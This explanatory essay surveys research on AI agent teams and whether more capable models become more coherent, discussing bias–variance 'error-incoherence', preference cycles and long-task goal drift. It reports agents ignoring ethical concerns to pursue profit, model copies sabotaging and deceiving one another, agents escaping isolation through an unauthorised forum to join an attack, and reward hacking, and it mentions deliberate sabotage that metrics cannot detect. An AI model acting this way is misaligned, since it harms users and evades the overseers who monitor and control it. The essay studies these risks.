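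Knowing which member is the expert may not be enough for a team to use that expertise well. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams did worse than their best member even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

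### When part of the purpose gets lost

The common purpose usually includes limits as well as a goal. A user who wants higher profits would normally object to some ways of getting them, but a brief for one part of the work may mention only the profits.

Infobae describes a study by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, that compared teams with single agents on 12 simulated tasks. In every task, the teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a strategy aimed at customers in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

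The researchers attribute the difference to how the teams divided the work. An agent that calculated financial projections focused on that task, and no agent was responsible for the overall effect. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or excluded them from later conversations. The difference was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with two earlier models, so it isn't an inevitable result of dividing work. Still, a safety test of one agent may reveal little about a team made of copies of it.

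### Are copies of one model subagents?

Anthropic's research on multi-agent systems suggests that the aims of copies of a model depend heavily on their instructions, even though the copies have the same parameters. In one experiment, three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They didn't know about one another at first, and soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

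These copies pass the test for having an aim, since each found new ways to continue when another blocked it. They weren't subagents in the full sense, because they weren't parts of a larger agent with a common task. But an orchestrator could create the same conflict within a team by giving two helpers incompatible instructions.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these truces, the agents agreed to a contest and let the fastest version win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, much as a bidder or voter might try to manipulate an auction or election. The losing agents accepted the result, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

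Copies can also be too similar. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A team of copies with identical briefs therefore explores less than its size suggests. Giving the agents different briefs adds variety but can also cause conflict.

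Conflict is harder to avoid when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a leader and clearly stating priorities helped agents share a budget. Food orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages.

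Agents can also unite around a purpose that nobody gave them. Infobae reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research analysed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate through an unauthorised forum. When agents on the forum worked out how to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. They knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the forum's research.

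Martin and colleagues relied on outside controls as well as the agents' shared goal. The agents in the Fermat experiment had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

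## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

When teams of Anthropic's models built a game, the newer models interfered with one another less than the older ones did. Many people expect the same trend within a single model, because a system that works against itself will struggle to finish a long, difficult task.

Others expect AI systems to become less coherent as they become more capable. A chess program can only be inconsistent about chess, but a model that also writes software, runs a shop and gives legal advice has many more ways to contradict itself. Hägele and colleagues add that language models are dynamical systems, in which each step depends on the current state, and that almost no possible systems of this kind reliably pursue a fixed objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes a good reply from Claude Opus 4.5: almost no dynamical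 systems produce grammatical English either, but language models do, because developers train them to.

Experiments have tested both expectations, but they measure different things: consistent behaviour, coherent preferences, or whether an agent's actions work together over a long task.

### What error-incoherence measures

The "Hot Mess" study is about how consistently AI models behave. In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

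Their split of the error into bias and variance is easiest to work out for a software test that a model passes with probability p. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1. The average squared error is 1 − p. The model's average result is p, so its bias squared is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to the total error:

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

For a single test, error-incoherence (the variance's share of this total) is therefore p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p, the pass rate.

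| Pass rate | Total error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two runs give different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 2% |

A model that improves from 50% to 99% becomes much more consistent in the ordinary sense, but its error-incoherence almost doubles.

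With several tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the model fails more often. Suppose two models each pass 90% of their attempts across ten tests. One passes each test nine times out of ten and scores 0.9. The other always passes nine tests and never passes the tenth, so it scores 0. The difference matters because retrying will usually fix the first model's failures but never the second's.

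The score doesn't show why a model fails. If a model writes 30 programs that fail the same test for 30 unrelated reasons, it scores 0, just as it would if it had a fixed wrong aim. A model that deliberately sabotages one program in ten scores 0.9, the same score it would get if those failures were accidents. RobertM complains that the study more or less assumes that deceptive models of this kind don't exist.

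### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models spent reasoning about them. In every setting, questions with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, as did software repairs that took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time they asked it about being disconnected.

Difficulty could explain this. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.05 on both easy and hard questions, but its variance is 0.05 on easy ones and 0.15 on hard ones because it makes more slips. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75 although its aims haven't changed. A commenter on RobertM's post thought this explanation made the finding trivially obvious.

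To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. They found a similar difference between longer and shorter attempts at the same software repair.

This is a good answer to the objection that some questions are harder than others, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On the same question, short arguments may be able to support only one answer while long arguments can support three, whichever model is answering. A model may also reason longer because it is already unsure. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It should have risen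 if length itself were the problem.

Averaging several answers had a larger effect. o4-mini answered each question in a set of graduate-level science questions 320 times, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias squared and variance both start at 0.1, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.025 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent can average its answers while it is deciding which file to delete, but it can't average the deletions themselves.

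### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent on easy general knowledge questions and more error-incoherent on the hardest ones, though the increase was noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3.

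RobertM argues that the study's abstract emphasised the results that fitted its theory. In most experiments, larger models were about as coherent as smaller ones or more coherent. Even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five difficulty groups and rose only slightly in the hardest.

The clearest rise in incoherence came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

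RobertM objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they had another goal. A commenter defending the study replied that if a network became a strong optimiser before it learned the right objective, its errors would be consistent, so the result is some evidence against that danger. But all the training examples came from an optimiser with the right objective, so the networks had little opportunity to become good at pursuing a wrong one.

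One of the study's authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised its blog post, replacing the claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the more cautious claim that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. Hägele and colleagues now call the result about long tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with known right answers, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

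The "Hot Mess" paper also makes an exception for models trained on the wrong objective. Their mistakes should become more consistent as the models improve. For example, if a grader rewards programs that pass the tests whether or not they work, a better model will learn to exploit this more reliably. The paper's argument is therefore a reason to worry less about goals that nobody trained a model to have, but not to worry less about badly chosen training goals.

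### Getting easy questions right every time

A more direct way to measure consistency is to count how often a model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. Small failure rates add up quickly under this rule: if a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time.

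All five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could generally answer correctly but didn't always do so. Most of their few errors would probably count as incoherent by the "Hot Mess" measure, but they were still far more consistent than the weakest model, which scored only 19% when it had to be right every time. More capable models can therefore be more consistent overall even if a larger share of their errors is random.

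The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception.

### Do preferences become more coherent?

A model can give the same answers every time and still contradict itself, for example by always saying that it is both outgoing and shy. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that a model called Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on opposing personality statements about 21% of the time.

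Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences fit a utility function. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

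P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average utilities are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of more capable models better, and cycles became rarer. A model that chose at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also gave lotteries values closer to the average utility of their prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

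Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the models' preferences becoming more complete. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts predicts a similar trend, but these answers are weak evidence for it because the models had to choose "A" or "B". A model that couldn't rank two outcomes would therefore look the same as one that found them equally good.

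In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tried a harder test. Suppose a model would rather save a wetland than build a library. It should still choose the wetland if the rescue becomes more thorough. If it prefers the more thorough rescue to the original, the original to the library, and the library to the more thorough rescue, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Each model chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows how often some of the models passed.

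| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

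The average pass rate across all the models and settings was 59.5%, but the test is strict. A model fails if there is a drop at any of the six steps from the worst version to the best. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, a model would pass about 61% of the time. A model can also pass by making the same choice whatever the version, and Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little. Misunderstanding the versions can't explain the failures, because when the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average.

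The two studies are therefore compatible. A utility function captures the general direction of a model's preferences, but many close comparisons contradict it. The earlier study covered a wide range of models, including some very weak ones, so coherence may increase as models go from weak to moderately capable and then increase less steadily.

Other work also finds that models' values are broadly stable but vary in detail. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models share a concentrated set of values, but that their answers swing when researchers repeat a question. It concludes that a model's values are better described as a distribution than as a fixed point. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences reported by Mazeika and colleagues remained stable under translation into seven languages and changes in wording, but argues that the context in which people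 use a model can reshape them.

A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Gu and colleagues that found substantial differences between the two. Coherent answers to a questionnaire are therefore limited evidence that an agent will act coherently.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent on a long task needs its later actions to build on its earlier ones. If we treat those actions as parts of the agent, a long task tests whether its parts are coordinated. Someone who repeatedly makes commitments and then abandons them fails this test, even if each decision seems reasonable at the time.

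*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

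Vending-Bench dates from early 2025, and agents have since completed much harder projects. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem kept to their purpose throughout, although they had help from a proof checker. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted when they continued from the work record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A stronger model may therefore fail to correct a weaker member of its team.

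Drift is hard to catch because each action can look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that checking the finished work may reveal the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of effort. The paper proposes training a separate agent to detect and correct drift during the task.

An agent can also become much better at keeping its goal and still fail just as often if people give it longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of losing its goal at each step and never recovers. It will finish 1,000 steps with its goal intact 37% of the time. An agent that is ten times less likely to lose its goal at each step will do so 90% of the time, but on tasks of 10,000 steps its success rate drops back to 37%.

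### Does becoming coherent take a different kind of effort?

In an online debate about AI risk, one writer argued that people become more capable by taking courses, earning money or making powerful friends, but become more coherent by spending a long time working out what they want. A mind with limited time has to choose between learning about the world and examining itself. Children and language models also acquire many of their habits before they can examine them.

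Another participant replied that tasks, rather than minds, require coherence. Any system that finishes a long project has to direct thousands of actions toward the same result, whatever else is going on inside it. AI companies are training models to finish long projects, so we should expect models to become more coherent in this sense.

The first writer largely accepted this, but thought it applied to each piece of work and not to the model as a whole. A builder who finishes a hospital one year and a casino the next can be perfectly organised on both jobs without having a single purpose for the two. Similarly, a model might pursue each user's goal coherently but have no goal of its own that lasts between conversations.

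There is clearer evidence that more capable models are more coherent within a task than that they have a single lasting goal. Models have become much better at long projects, but their preferences still contain contradictions and depend on context. Training can still produce a motive that covers many tasks, as it seems to have done in o3, whose later versions sided more with their grader. Such a motive could make a model more coherent even if nobody trained it to examine its aims.

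Learning can also reduce coherence for a while. A commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of a student who memorises some theorems from a textbook. The student can now solve more problems, but their knowledge is less well connected than before because they don't see how the theorems relate to anything else.

Another commenter suggested that a capable agent might leave some of its internal conflicts alone because fixing them would take too many resources. Suppose these conflicts waste 5% of the agent's computing time, and removing them would take as much computing as the agent uses in a month. Over a year, the fix would save only about 60% of the computing it took, so the agent would do better to tolerate the conflicts. Over ten years, the fix would save six times what it took. An agent with long-term plans therefore has more reason to make itself coherent than an equally capable one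 that will soon be switched off.
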